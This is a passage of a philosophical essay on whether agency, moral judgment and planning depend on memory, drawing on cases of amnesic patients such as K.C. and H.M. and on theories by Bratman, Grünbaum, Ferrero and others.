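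Her work in court shows that a person can decide consistently over many years without remembering any of her decisions. She reaches the same answer because she applies the same knowledge and skill to the same question. Other people also help by bringing her the question with the papers attached, and she can look up her earlier rulings. All this is what one would expect if agency depended only on the present.

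Her morning in Malaysia shows a real loss, but she suffers it after the decision. *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* distinguishes an agent's responsibility for an act when she does it from her responsibility for it later, and ties the later kind to psychological connectedness rather than simply to being the same person. On this view, the judge could have been fully responsible for the divorce on the day she chose it and less responsible for it in Malaysia.

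Gerrans and Kennett could reply that something was already wrong when she chose. She knew the cost of living in Malaysia and the length of the flight, but she could not imagine waking up there without her family. If this is right, she decided without information that most people would want. This seems a better argument than the one about her sense of ownership, but the example does not test it separately, because it moves both from other people's affairs to her own and from the time of the decision to long afterwards. If she woke up and learned that she had sent a man to prison for twenty years, that decision would seem like someone else's too.

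If she left a record of her reasons, she can also read it on waking and see whether she agrees. If she does, she endorses the decision a second time, and it is not obvious what a feeling of ownership would add to her agency. If she doesn't, she is stuck with the results of a choice she rejects, and her money is gone. People with good memories also regret emigrating, but they can usually recall what misled them, whereas she has to rely on what she wrote down.

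### From moral judgment to mental time travel

In their 2010 paper, Gerrans and Kennett made the bolder claim that a person needs mental time travel even to make a moral judgment. They were arguing against theories that treat a moral judgment as a gut feeling, and against theories that treat it as a belief that need not motivate the person who holds it, just as someone can know a rule of etiquette and not care about it. Neither kind of judgment seems to require a person to imagine herself at another time.

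Fileva and Tresan set out the argument in five steps:

1. Moral judgments are essentially normative, which means roughly that they bear on what someone has reason to do.
2. They can be normative only for moral agents.
3. Therefore, moral judgments require moral agents.
4. Moral agency requires mental time travel.
5. Therefore, moral judgments require mental time travel.

Fileva and Tresan accept step 1 and dispute the rest. They think step 3 reverses the relation. On a common view, a moral agent is someone who can both make moral judgments and be influenced by them. Someone might have the first ability without the second. In a summary of their paper, Fileva and Tresan give the example of a person whose will is thoroughly impaired by depression or addiction but who can still tell right from wrong.

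In their view, step 2 depends on the assumptions that moral requirements are requirements of reason and that a judgment is normative for someone only if it is deeply connected with her capacity for rational motivation. Gerrans and Kennett do not defend these assumptions, and many of the philosophers they criticise reject both.

Fileva and Tresan suspect that the second assumption looks obvious because the word "force" is ambiguous. Gerrans and Kennett connect normativity with having reasons whose "force" does not depend on a person's immediate responses to what is in front of her. "Force" can mean how good a reason is or how strongly it moves someone. For example, a student may have a better reason to study than to go to a party, even though the party attracts her more. It is fairly uncontroversial that a good reason stays good when a distraction turns up, but Gerrans and Kennett need the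 much more controversial claim that the reason must be able to move the person despite the distraction.

Step 4 is the most relevant to whether agency requires memory. Fileva and Tresan concede that someone who acts on principle probably has to be aware of her past actions and future options, and of whether they fit her principles, but they doubt that this awareness has to be experiential. A woman who knows that she promised to repay a friend in June, and that buying a car in May would leave her without the money, can see the conflict without reliving the promise or picturing her friend's face.

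They add that studies of patients could show at most that humans need mental time travel. They compare mental time travel with sympathy, which the philosopher Richard Boyd thinks people ordinarily need to judge how others are faring. If he is right, unsympathetic people will tend to make worse moral judgments, but only because of how human psychology happens to work. It would not follow that sympathy is part of what a moral judgment is.

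Gerrans and Kennett reply that they would be happy to have made a claim about real humans and human nature. This is sensible, but it concedes a lot. A theory of what moral judgment is can be true even if humans usually need vivid imagination to judge well. A claim about humans also depends on what actual patients can do.

### The patients

Gerrans and Kennett distinguish two ways of losing mental time travel. People with amnesia have lost the experiences they would draw on. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, still have those experiences but cannot retrieve and use them at will. Gerrans and Kennett think people in both groups can say what someone ought to do but have trouble turning this into a judgment about what they themselves should do.

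E.V.R., who had frontal brain damage, could take hours to decide where to have dinner. He would discuss each restaurant's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still fail to choose. In a test of solving social problems, he came up with many options but said he still would not know what to do.

Fileva and Tresan point out that choosing a restaurant need not involve any moral judgment. When researchers asked E.V.R. about right and wrong, he answered without hesitation. He said that a man with three starving children was wrong to steal food, because he could have begged for it. He also said that a psychiatrist was wrong to refuse to treat a man who had killed a fellow castaway for food, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat his patients. He was reluctant to decide whether a husband should steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife.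 But that question was about someone else, so his reluctance hardly suggests that he had difficulty only with decisions about himself.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained E.V.R.'s indecision differently. On his account, E.V.R. could reason perfectly well, but none of his options felt better or worse than the others. He could manage in the laboratory, where he had a few clearly described options, but not in everyday life, where there are too many to assess by reasoning alone. Gerrans and Kennett object that this leaves out the autobiographical context in which people make and keep choices. Fileva and Tresan reply that the importance of that context is the point in dispute. Zarpentine, in *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect* (2016), also argues that Gerrans and Kennett misinterpret the research on this kind of brain damage.

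Whoever is right, E.V.R.'s case is weak evidence about whether agency requires memory. Gerrans and Kennett themselves classify him as still having his memories, so his case could show that memories are of little help to someone who cannot use them, but not that a person without memories could not be an agent.

The psychologist Donald Stuss described a patient with amnesia who could no longer hold a full-time job but would not accept partial disability. Stuss asked her to sit in her supervisor's chair and assess the employee supposedly sitting in her own. As supervisor, she recommended that the employee stay off the road and apply for a disability pension, and she set out a logical way of finding the best one. Back in her own chair, she said she was determined to return to work and would be back to her old level within a year or two.

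Fileva and Tresan attribute this to ordinary wishful thinking, which playing the supervisor temporarily relieved. Stuss's own conclusion supports Gerrans and Kennett somewhat more, since he thought the patient could not use knowledge she had to make decisions about her future. But many people with good memories give better advice to others than to themselves. Someone would have to compare her with such people to find out whether amnesia caused her difficulty.

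R.B. could remember scenes from his life, such as studying with friends in a residence hall, but they did not feel like his. He said remembering them was like imagining an experience that someone else had described to him. Gerrans and Kennett say he had lost what Tulving called "autonoetic awareness", the feeling that an experience is one's own. They think this feeling is so subtle that people notice it only when it is missing. They argue that someone who cannot automatically experience her own past principles as hers will be less of an agent.

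If R.B. described his experience accurately, a person can keep the content of episodic memories but lose the sense that those memories are their own. A good memory would then not guarantee the sense of ownership that Gerrans and Kennett think agents need. But Gerrans and Kennett do not report that R.B. made bad decisions or abandoned his commitments. Without such evidence, we can use his case to identify the feeling, but we cannot conclude from it that agency depends on that feeling.

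Fileva and Tresan offer H.M. as a counterexample. He said he was glad that what his surgeon had learned from him had helped other people. He also said he could never have been a neurosurgeon because he wore glasses, and blood might have spurted onto them and made him injure a patient. Fileva and Tresan count this as a moral judgment about himself, and it does look like one. But it is weak evidence about people with no episodic memory, because H.M. still remembered some events from before his operation. Fileva and Tresan consider K.C. a better test. Craver's 2016 study of moral judgment in people with amnesia addresses the question more directly than anything H.M. said in conversation.

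Their most useful point is that a person can have trouble carrying out a judgment without having trouble making it. Amnesia makes it very hard to follow a plan, but someone who forgets on Tuesday to return the money she owes may have judged correctly on Monday that she ought to return it. This seems right, and it weakens the argument about moral judgment more than it weakens the claim about agency. A woman who regularly judges well and then fails to act has still lost some ability to pursue her goals over time.

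### Whether understanding time requires memory

Memory might also matter to agency in a more basic way. A person could not make plans without understanding that some things have already happened and others are still to come. Hoerl (1999) argues in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Past* that people can understand this only if they have episodic memories, and that they need such memories throughout their lives, not only while learning what words like "past" mean.

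H.M. seems at first to refute him. During a two-week stay at a research centre, he rang for the nurse on three nights and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there. He told the researchers that "every day is alone in itself". Hoerl thinks that H.M. must have understood what the past is, since he realised that there had been events in his life that he could no longer recall. He explains this by the memories H.M. still had from before the operation. His argument can be reconstructed as follows:

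1. To understand time, a person must grasp that events that are now past were once present, and before that were still in the future.
2. Knowing the dates or the order of events does not give her this understanding.
3. Neither do facts she has retained without remembering how she learned them, or habits that past events have left in her.
4. Episodic memory does, because it makes her aware of the particular past event from which her knowledge comes.
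5. Therefore, she understands time only as long as she has some episodic memories.

Hoerl supports the second step with an example from the philosopher John Perry. A professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but he will not leave for it until he also believes that it is now noon. Someone could know the date of every event in history and still not know what time it is. For the third step, Hoerl uses an experiment by Édouard Claparède, who hid a pin between his fingers and pricked the hand of a woman with severe amnesia. Minutes later she had forgotten, but she pulled her hand away when he reached for it. When asked why, she said that people sometimes have pins hidden in their hands. The pinprick had changed her behavior, even though she had no thought about the past.

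Philosophers still disagree about the conclusion. McCormack (1999), in *Temporal Concepts and Episodic Memory*, questioned the claim that severely amnesic patients have no concept of the past, while Debus (2013) argued that nobody can grasp that concept without recollecting some particular past events.

K.C. is a much harder case for Hoerl than H.M., because he had lost all his episodic memories. When the psychologist Shayna Rosenbaum interviewed him, he described the future as events that haven't happened yet and the past as events that already have. He said that he could change the future "by doing different things" but could not change the past, and that a murderer could never undo the murder. Asked why a future event would not always be in the future, he answered, "Because time moves on." Craver and colleagues add that another man with amnesia, D.B., could also answer questions about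 the order and passage of time.

Hoerl's third step fails. K.C. had only facts he knew without remembering how he learned them, and these were enough for him to understand time. Steps 1 and 2 can stand, because K.C.'s answers were about events moving from the future into the past as well as their order.

A defender of Hoerl might say that K.C. was only repeating phrases he had picked up. Craver and colleagues take this worry seriously and compare it with the way people blind from birth can use visual metaphors. But K.C. could also apply the ideas to his own life. Given fifteen events from a twenty-year period, he put ten in the right order on a timeline. Of the other five, he did not know about four (three accidents and the time he had his hair permed). He placed the fifth, the Expo 67 world's fair, by thinking about its year and ignoring the other events. He systematically placed events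 closer to the present and to one another than they had been. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored very low on living for present pleasure and high on orientation to the future.

Another possible reply is that K.C. had some episodic memory left that nobody had detected. Hoerl himself doubts that anyone could establish that a patient's memory loss was complete. But if every sign that a patient understands time counts as evidence of hidden memories, no patient could be a counterexample to the claim.

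K.C.'s case does not rule out that people need memory to learn the concept of the past. He was about thirty when he had his accident, so he had learned what the past is while his memory still worked. Hoerl quotes Wittgenstein's remark that man "learns the concept of the past by remembering", and this may be true even if people can later keep the concept without the memories.

An agent may need more than K.C.'s understanding of time. Vicentini de Medeiros argues that moral agents must be able to imagine what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and to feel regret. He builds on an argument by Hoerl and Teresa McCormack that regret helps people decide better next time and that people can regret only what they can recollect.

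K.C. described regret as wishing that one hadn't done something, and said that people who feel it are mad at themselves and try to make things right. But he could not name a regret of his own. This might be the kind of gap that Gerrans and Kennett have in mind, in which a person knows all about an attitude but never has it. However, K.C. also couldn't think of anything that his mother or Richard Nixon might regret, so he may just have had a general difficulty in coming up with examples. He was also, by all accounts, contented, and may have had little to regret.

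### A life as a story

Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Marya Schechtman, give a similar role to stories. On these narrative accounts, broadly speaking, a person's actions belong together because she understands them as parts of her own continuing story. The judge's move to Malaysia might make sense as the end of a story about a long and unhappy marriage, but when she wakes up there, she doesn't know the earlier parts of that story.

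Hardt argues in *Storytelling agents* that narrative is more basic than mental time travel. In her view, mental time travel contributes to agency because it is one instance of a general capacity to understand events as a narrative. That capacity involves an embodied sense of self, which arises together with emotional involvement in the events, and an ability to combine parts into many different sequences. If Hardt is right, someone who can no longer imagine her own future might still use the broader capacity to follow a novel or make sense of a friend's divorce.

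Evidence is mixed on whether people with episodic amnesia keep this capacity. According to the title of Craver's 2017 study, their ability to construct narratives is intact, but in 2014 Craver and colleagues cited findings that such patients have profound difficulty retelling stories they know as general knowledge.

Even if a person needs a life story, she may not have to remember it. Nobody remembers being born or learning to talk, but we include these events in our stories because other people have told us about them. K.C. knew his date of birth. He knew that he had finished high school and visited New Orleans during college, and that he had had a brother who was now dead. He could even update his view of himself. Before the accident he had been something of a daredevil who worked for rock bands, and afterwards he was quiet and calm. When researchers asked him to describe himself, he described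 his personality as it was after the accident.

Past thoughts and feelings are harder to know as fact. Lawlor (2005), in *Reason and the past*, argues that people can infer their past attitudes, and that how well this works depends on how rational and consistent they are. If the judge knows that she has always hated cold weather and that her marriage had been unhappy for years, she can infer a good deal about why she is in Malaysia. This method will mislead her about decisions she made out of character, which are the ones she would most want explained.

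R.B. would probably say that a story pieced together in this way still sounds like someone else's. A narrative theorist who agrees with him has to show that the feeling of ownership affects what people can do, as Gerrans and Kennett do, and explain how Strawson manages without it. A theorist who asks only that a person know her story and use it can count K.C. as having one, at least in outline. But K.C.'s outline mostly covered the past, and a life story helps someone act only if it also includes what she has decided to do next. The judge could learn those decisions from a notebook, but she might still have to decide all over again, as with the card about the pipe inspection.

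## The view that plans need a lasting memory of commitments

On Thursday the woman from the kitchen finds her card about the pipe inspection. Someone with an ordinary memory who had written the same card would just ring the plumber. She knows what she planned, but she is no longer settled on doing it, so she has to ask herself whether the pipe still needs looking at, whether anyone has already called, and whether it is worth the money.

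Some philosophers think planning requires a kind of memory that does more than record facts, because a planner has to stay committed to the plan.

### What plans do

The view starts from Bratman's planning theory. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) observes that almost everything people do intentionally is part of a longer activity they have partly planned. Such plans settle practical questions, raise further questions about how to carry them out, rule out some of the possible answers and guide action.

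Suppose a man decides in March to go to his sister's wedding in June. That settles whether he will go, but he now has to work out how to get there and who will feed the cat. The decision also rules out conflicting options. When a friend offers him a concert ticket for the same day, he says he is busy without comparing the concert with the wedding. As *Beyond Deliberation* points out, agents tend to drop an option that conflicts with a plan before they work out its value, even if they would have valued it highly. A model like Sripada's, in which people consult their values at each decision, does not explain this.

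People need plans because they have limited time and ability to think, and a plan lets them do some of the thinking in advance. According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), a planner's plans should be consistent, include the necessary means and be stable over time. A stable plan can still be revised. Bratman describes a law student who learns something new and switches from criminal law to tort law, while keeping her overall plan to earn the degree. Staying with criminal law despite what she had learned would have been stubborn.

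Filtering makes a special demand on memory because an earlier commitment has to come to mind when only the new option has been mentioned. The man has to think of the wedding when his friend mentions the concert, and an invitation in a drawer will not remind him. Similarly, if a friend asks the woman in the kitchen on Wednesday to spend all of Thursday together, her card will help only if she sees it before she agrees. She could avoid this problem by always checking a diary before she agrees to anything, provided she already had that habit.

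### Motives that speak for the agent

Bratman also makes a claim about endorsement. Frankfurt had trouble explaining why a higher-order desire should speak for an agent when it is only one more desire. Bratman looks at what an attitude does over time. In outline, his reasoning is:

1. What makes someone the same agent over the years is, broadly as Locke thought, that her states of mind at different times are connected and continuous.
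2. Plans and policies create many of these connections, since today's plan refers to what she planned yesterday and to what she will do tomorrow.
3. An attitude can speak for an agent if its role is to hold her life together in this way.
4. Therefore, her plans and policies, including her policies about which desires to treat as reasons, have a claim to speak for her that a passing desire lacks.

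A review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* traces the second step to his theory of intention, which treats intentions as tools for coordinating what a person does at different times.

If Bratman is right, endorsement depends on more than the present. Suppose the woman sincerely decides at noon to stop resenting her brother, but forgets the decision within ten minutes. Frankfurt's early account allows that she fully identified with her decision while it lasted. On Bratman's account, there is less reason to treat the decision as where she stands, because it connects with nothing she does later.

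The argument depends on a particular theory of personal identity. Someone who thinks that being the same person is just being the same living animal will not see why attitudes that connect a person's mental states should have special authority. The third step is also doubtful, because a lasting plan can organise someone's life without expressing what he stands for. Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* describes an addict who hates his addiction but plans carefully to get his next batch of drugs. His intentions can be stable and organise his week, but if he is divided deeply enough, his actions may not be fully his own.

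In his 2017 essay, Bratman separates governing oneself at a time from governing oneself over time. Governing oneself at a time requires that a coherent standpoint guide what the agent does. Governing oneself over time requires such guidance at each relevant time and the right connections between those times. Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself successfully, but he does not govern himself while the sirens are singing.

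Bratman's main example comes from Sartre. A young man in wartime France has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he thinks the reasons for neither choice outweigh the reasons for the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Bratman accepts that the young man governs himself in making each decision, since each expresses something he values, but thinks that by switching he governs himself less well over time.

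This example suggests that lasting commitments matter less to endorsement than the four-step argument implies. The young man can endorse his second decision even though he has just abandoned the first. Bratman adds that an agent's standpoint at any time will normally contain plans and policies, so someone with no lasting plans would have a thinner standpoint, though it can still be her own.

Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, doubts that a single switch of this kind is irrational. If the reasons on each side are still equally good after the young man has begun to carry out his plan, he has no reason to prefer the option he chose first. Staying merely because he has already put effort into staying would be an example of the sunk cost fallacy. Ferrero thinks that someone who switches constantly may waste his time and eventually lose control of his life, but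 that this justifies a general habit of sticking to decisions, not a rule for every case.

Bratman explains why connections over time matter by comparing one person at different times with several people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to what the other does. Similarly, a woman may decide in the morning how she will answer a difficult question at an interview that evening. In the morning she intends that her decision will last and that she will act on it. In the evening she intends to follow through, and fits the details to what she decided. The painters can influence each other, but her evening self cannot influence her morning self, so Bratman finds a closer parallel in a cathedral that several generations build.

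But the masons who finish a cathedral do not remember anyone's decision to start it. They work from drawings and from what older masons taught them, and each has to join the project for himself. If this closely parallels one person acting over time, written plans could provide the connections Bratman cares about, as memory does. The woman in the kitchen could similarly join her own project each morning.

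### Resuming without deciding again

Grünbaum thinks written plans would not be enough. His example is the man who stops assembling furniture, has lunch and then carries on. The argument has five steps:

1. After lunch, the man resumes without deciding again, and he still acts freely and rationally.
2. If he remembered only what he had been doing, he would still have to decide whether to continue.
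3. Remembering that he had decided to do it does not help, because this is just another fact for him to take into account.
4. If he had to decide again after every interruption, his plans would not be stable.
5. Therefore, stable plans require a long-term memory that preserves the commitment itself, and not just information about it.

Psychologists divide prospective memory into two parts. *Sleep Improves Prospective Remembering by Facilitating Spontaneous-Associative Retrieval Processes* distinguishes remembering that one has something to do from remembering what it is. Grünbaum's commitment seems to be distinct from both, because a person can remember that he meant to call someone at four, and what about, and still wonder whether to call.

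According to UniDistance's *Exploring the interplay of daily demands and future intentions*, memory failure accounts for only about 10–14% of the intentions that people do not fulfil. The rest mostly fail because priorities change, time runs out or motivation is low. These figures support Grünbaum's distinction between remembering an intention and staying committed to it. They also show that people with ordinary memories often drop or postpone things they have decided to do, so they differ less from the woman with her card than it first appears.

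Grünbaum illustrates life without memory for commitments with Leonard Shelby, the hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and relies on notes and photographs. If Shelby finds a note that reads "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether this is something he intends to do, something he has already done or an order meant for someone else. Grünbaum compares the note to an alien message in a bottle. Shelby ought at least to think about what it means before he acts on it.

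Grünbaum then imagines moving the notes into Shelby's brain. This "internalist Shelby" has a long-term memory that stores statements and images, but no special memory for commitments. When he recalls one of these statements, he again has to consider what to do about it, just as he does when he finds a note. So, for Grünbaum, moving the information into the head does not turn it into a commitment, because that depends on the form in which the mind keeps a decision.

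But Shelby's notes are also unusually bad. Much of his trouble would disappear if the note gave the date, the man's name, the reasons for the decision and whether he had carried it out. Internalist Shelby could have all this information too, and would then know what he had decided and that he had not yet done it. Grünbaum has to say that even this Shelby must deliberate again, which is much less obvious than the claim that a man should deliberate before following an unexplained instruction to kill someone.

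Grünbaum's own proposal is the "state-transition account", on which the man's commitment persists over lunch but becomes inactive, as one's knowledge of a friend's address is inactive while one is thinking about something else. Remembering the commitment is the same state becoming active again in working memory, where it can control what he does. Because he is still committed, he does not have to interpret a message from his earlier self.

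Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk (2021) offer a mathematical model of part of this process in *A new cognitive model of long-term memory for intentions*. They treat retrieval as a race, partly governed by chance, between stored intentions that might be relevant. If something like this is right, a person could forget to ring a friend even though her intention to do so was still stored, because another intention was retrieved first. The model describes how intentions come to mind, but it does not by itself establish that what comes to mind is a commitment rather than a record of one.

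*Beyond Deliberation* suggests that the content of a stored commitment can also become more abstract while the agent is not thinking about it. Someone who set out to get one particular job may later be committed only to a certain kind of career, so that a job her plan once excluded is now acceptable. If this happens, memory may keep her committed without preserving exactly what she committed herself to. A written plan kept in a drawer would preserve the wording, but she may no longer care about it.

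### Doing an unpleasant task on Monday

An invented example shows what keeping a commitment could add. A woman has to fill in a tax form between Monday and Thursday. Sending it off is worth 10 to her, and the effort of doing it subtracts 3 from that. Each day she delays, there is a 10% chance that the task will become impossible.

On Sunday evening, she can see that Monday is the best day to do the form, because it gives her 10 − 3, or 7, whereas Tuesday gives her only 0.9 × 7, or 6.3. But suppose the work feels twice as burdensome on the day she has to do it. On Monday morning, doing the form now seems worth 10 − 6, or 4, and doing it tomorrow still seems worth 6.3. If she decides from scratch, she puts it off. She makes the same comparison on Tuesday and Wednesday, and does the form on Thursday if she still can. The chance that she can is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729.

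| Agent | Comparison on Monday | Day she acts | Expected value, counting the cost as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides afresh, feels today's cost double | 4 today, 6.3 tomorrow | Thursday, if still possible | 0.729 × 7, about 5.1 |
| Keeps Sunday's decision | None | Monday | 7 |
| Decides afresh, no bias | 7 today, 6.3 tomorrow | Monday | 7 |

Knowing her own weakness does not help her. If she realises on Monday that she will keep delaying until Thursday, she compares 4 today with about 5.1 on Thursday and still delays. She would get the form done on Monday if she stuck to Sunday's decision.

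The unbiased woman in the last row also acts on Monday, although she remembers no decision. The commitment matters here only because the first woman's preferences shift far enough. If today's work felt like 3.6 to her instead of 6, doing it now would seem worth 6.4, and she would do it on Monday without any commitment.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* gives a similar example, in which people do unpleasant tasks early in the week when they could put them off. In its abstract, the paper rejects three possible reinforcement-learning explanations for why they do not wait.

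The first explanation is that people's choices reveal their true preferences, so if a woman fills in the form on Monday, it was not really a burden for her compared with the alternatives. This explanation implies that no one can resist temptation, because anyone who seems to resist it was not tempted.

On the second explanation, she works out the growing risk of delay and adopts a higher-level policy that makes her act early. In the tax example, she has already counted the risk and it is not enough to make her act, so the policy would have to do so. But a policy adopted on Sunday that still governs her on Monday, when waiting looks better by her calculations, is much like a commitment.

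The third is that she simulates the task in advance and links its steps into a single unit, which she can carry out without assessing each step. This might explain why she finishes the form once she has started, but it is less clear why she would start on Monday.

The argument gives good reason to think that people need something like a commitment to resist temptation, but weaker reason to think that reinforcement learning cannot provide one. A defender of the second explanation could accept the comparison and say that a commitment is a higher-level policy of this kind. The disagreement would then be about whether such a policy needs a special form of memory.

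There is some evidence from everyday life that delay itself makes people less likely to do what they intended. UniDistance reports that people are more likely to postpone intentions they find boring, and that the postponement, rather than the boredom, stops them from completing the task.

### Notebooks and trust

Andy Clark and David Chalmers make the best-known case for treating notes as memory in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.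 Part of their argument is that he always has the notebook with him and automatically trusts what he finds in it.

Grünbaum doubts that a notebook could hold Otto's intentions, even if it can hold his beliefs. He thinks reminders and calendars are not enough to keep a person's plans stable if she has no internal memory for commitments.

Otto's example does not refute this view, because the museum's address in his notebook is a fact that anyone can use. A stranger who reads the notebook learns where the museum is, but reading "Go to the museum on Saturday" does not commit her to going.

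Otto, however, is familiar with his notebook. Suppose he treats entries about what to do the way he treats addresses. On Saturday he reads "Museum today" and puts on his coat without asking whether he wants to go. He seems to be resuming a plan without deciding again. Grünbaum could reply that Otto must still have a lasting commitment in his head to follow his notebook. That is probably true, but it is a single general habit, which Otto might have formed long before he became ill. He does not need a separate memory for each commitment.

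Suppose the woman with the tax form forgets Sunday's decision but on Monday finds a note in her own handwriting that says, "I decided to do the form today." If she reconsiders, she will again compare 4 with 6.3 and put it off. But if she habitually does what her notes say without reconsidering, she will do the form and get the full 7. She gains by not reconsidering, and the habit lets her do that even though she has forgotten the decision.

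Trusting a note in this way may be no more reckless than trusting memory. A man who resumes work after lunch does not check that the commitment he remembers is the one he formed that morning. Scullin and Bugg found evidence that intentions can come back to mind even after they have been carried out, so someone with a normal memory can take a second dose of a pill by mistake, just as Shelby might act twice on the same note. Hinchman thinks that carrying out any intention means trusting the earlier self who formed it. On his account, someone can form an intention only if she can imagine looking back without regretting that trust. This seems to apply both to a woman who reads her own card and to one who remembers writing it.

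Notes and memories differ in reliability. Other people can tamper with a notebook, and its owner can lose it or forget to look at it. Memory usually supplies more of the context, including whether the task is already done. These are good reasons to prefer a functioning memory to notes, but they concern reliability, and a careful person could make her notes quite reliable.

People with normal memories also use external reminders. The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* discusses laboratory tasks in which people form intentions and carry them out after a short delay. Performance on these "intention offloading" tasks predicts whether people will fulfil a real intention over the following week, and does so better than more traditional tests of prospective memory. This suggests that external reminders are important in everyday planning. It does not show that reminders alone are enough,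 because healthy people usually remember something about their decision when they read a reminder.

### Relying on a past decision

In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), Ferrero explains why someone might reasonably act on an earlier decision without thinking it through again. He compares deciding in advance to dividing up work, because a person can deliberate when she has the time and information to do it well and rely on the result later.

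On this account, an agent's past decision gives her a reason to set aside the arguments on both sides and do what she decided, not a further argument for doing it. This spares her from deliberating again. She is justified in relying on the decision only if she has good grounds to believe that she would reach the same conclusion if she reconsidered.

This challenges the third step of Grünbaum's argument. Grünbaum treats the fact that one made a decision as another consideration to weigh, whereas Ferrero thinks it can be a reason not to weigh anything. Suppose the woman's card reads "Get the pipe inspected on Thursday. I decided this on Monday with the engineer's report in front of me." She no longer has the report, so she is in a worse position to decide now than on Monday, and she has good reason to ring the plumber without reconsidering. Ferrero is mainly concerned with people who remember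 their decisions, but this reasoning seems to apply to her too.

Ferrero later describes a remembered intention as a kind of summary of past reasoning. If thinking takes effort, and the agent takes the summary to be accurate and still justified, she ought to keep the intention unless she adopts another that she considers equally well supported. She can judge whether the summary is still justified by asking whether she is in any better position to decide now than she was before, without reviewing the original reasons.

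This works well when reconsidering would be a waste of effort, but less well for the tax form. On Monday morning, the woman expects that if she reconsidered, she would decide to wait. She therefore seems not to meet the condition for relying on her earlier decision just when she most needs to rely on it. Ferrero leaves open whether strong temptation calls for a further requirement of rationality.

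Bratman gives the example of a woman who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once she is there she will want more and think it a good idea. If she keeps to one drink, she seems to act against her judgment at the time, but if she has several, she abandons her plan. Bratman suggests that she may also care about governing her life over time. If she cares enough, this can change what she thinks best at the party, so that she then wants to keep her resolution. He admits that other concerns will sometimes outweigh this one.

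At the party, she has to have the concern and know that she made the resolution, but it is less clear that she has to remember making it. A woman who found the resolution on a note in her handbag could also care about keeping it, especially if the note explained why she made it. The concern would have to persist, but it is a lasting value, not a memory of a particular decision.

### Pursuing a project without a separate intention

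Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that desires and preferences alone cannot explain how people act over time, but thinks Bratman was wrong to add intention as another mental state. In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), he argues that intentions for the future are unnecessary because what philosophers say about them already follows from what it is to be doing something that takes time.

Tenenbaum gives the example of baking a cake. The baker turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a minute and then measures the flour. Listening to the radio is not a step in baking the cake, but baking still limits what she can do in the meantime. If a friend rings to ask for help with moving house, she says she can't because she is baking. Bratman attributes this filtering to plans, but Tenenbaum thinks it follows simply from the fact that she is baking a cake and should not do anything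 incompatible with that.

He adds that there may be no exact moment after which it is too late for her to stop listening and bake an acceptable cake. At every moment she may prefer to listen a little longer, since another millisecond will make no difference. Yet if she always does what she prefers, she will never bake the cake. Tenenbaum concludes that she can be rational at each moment and still irrational over the whole afternoon. At some point she has to go back to the kitchen even though she would rather keep listening. People often need rules to help them do this, such as a novelist's rule to write 2,000 words a week.

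If Tenenbaum is right, Grünbaum is looking for a memory of something that does not exist as a separate state. In the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum rejects adding any such "narrow mental state" to the theory. But he does not show that people can do without memory. While the baker is listening to the radio, she is not doing anything to make the cake. If she forgets about the cake completely, she will agree to help her friend move, and it becomes doubtful that she is still baking. Something has to keep the project going during these gaps, whether or not we call it an intention. The baker's memory usually does this, though a timer or a bowl of eggs on the counter could too.

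### Long projects and agency as such

Some activities seem impossible for an agent that cannot settle things in advance. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, contrasts a creature that moves towards sugar with someone who builds an arch. The creature gets closer with every step, so it has made progress even if it stops halfway. The builder must place each stone for the sake of the whole arch, which may collapse if he stops before adding the keystone. Ferrero argues that the builder could not do this kind of thing unless he kept the whole in view and could count on his own later cooperation.

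This view goes further than saying that commitments are useful. But Ferrero allows that someone can follow a detailed plan she made earlier by deferring to her past self, as if she had delegated the planning to someone else. She still has to think the project worthwhile, but it is not obvious that her original commitment must have survived in her mind.

Bratman's "frictionless deliberators", who reason instantly, would need even less. Ferrero supposes that they also have full information and stable values. They still have to carry out long projects, such as building the arch, step by step, but at each step they can work out what to do next without remembering what they intended. As long as the reasons for a project stay the same, they act as consistently as if they had committed to it.

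People have limited time to think, and their preferences can change. If they forgot every decision after an interruption, they would waste effort repeating their reasoning and would often decide differently the second time. This shows that people need some way to keep decisions settled if they are to complete long projects reliably, but not that they need a special memory inside the head, or that someone without one is not an agent. Bratman does not claim that either. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) describes adults as purposive agents who are also reflective planners, which leaves room for purposive agents who are not reflective planners.

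Forgetting an intention does not automatically make someone irrational. Ferrero argues that a person who forgets what she intended to do, and so fails to take the necessary steps, is not inconsistent, because she no longer has the intention. If she forgot everything she intended, she would lose the background that rational planning depends on, but Ferrero still would not count each lapse as a contradiction in her attitudes.

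Grünbaum himself says that an agent without long-term memory for commitments could stay committed to whatever it was currently attending to, but that an interruption would leave it with only facts about what it had been doing. Such facts were enough for the woman in the kitchen to get the valve shut.

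## What people with amnesia can foresee, choose and carry out

The woman in the kitchen is assumed to be able to reason, compare outcomes and make a short plan, but a real brain injury may not leave someone with all these abilities. Psychologists have tested people with amnesia on most of them, and the results vary a good deal between abilities and sometimes between patients with similar injuries.

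### Imagining an event

*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* recounts that when someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". The answer is reasonable, but so general that anyone could give it about any day.

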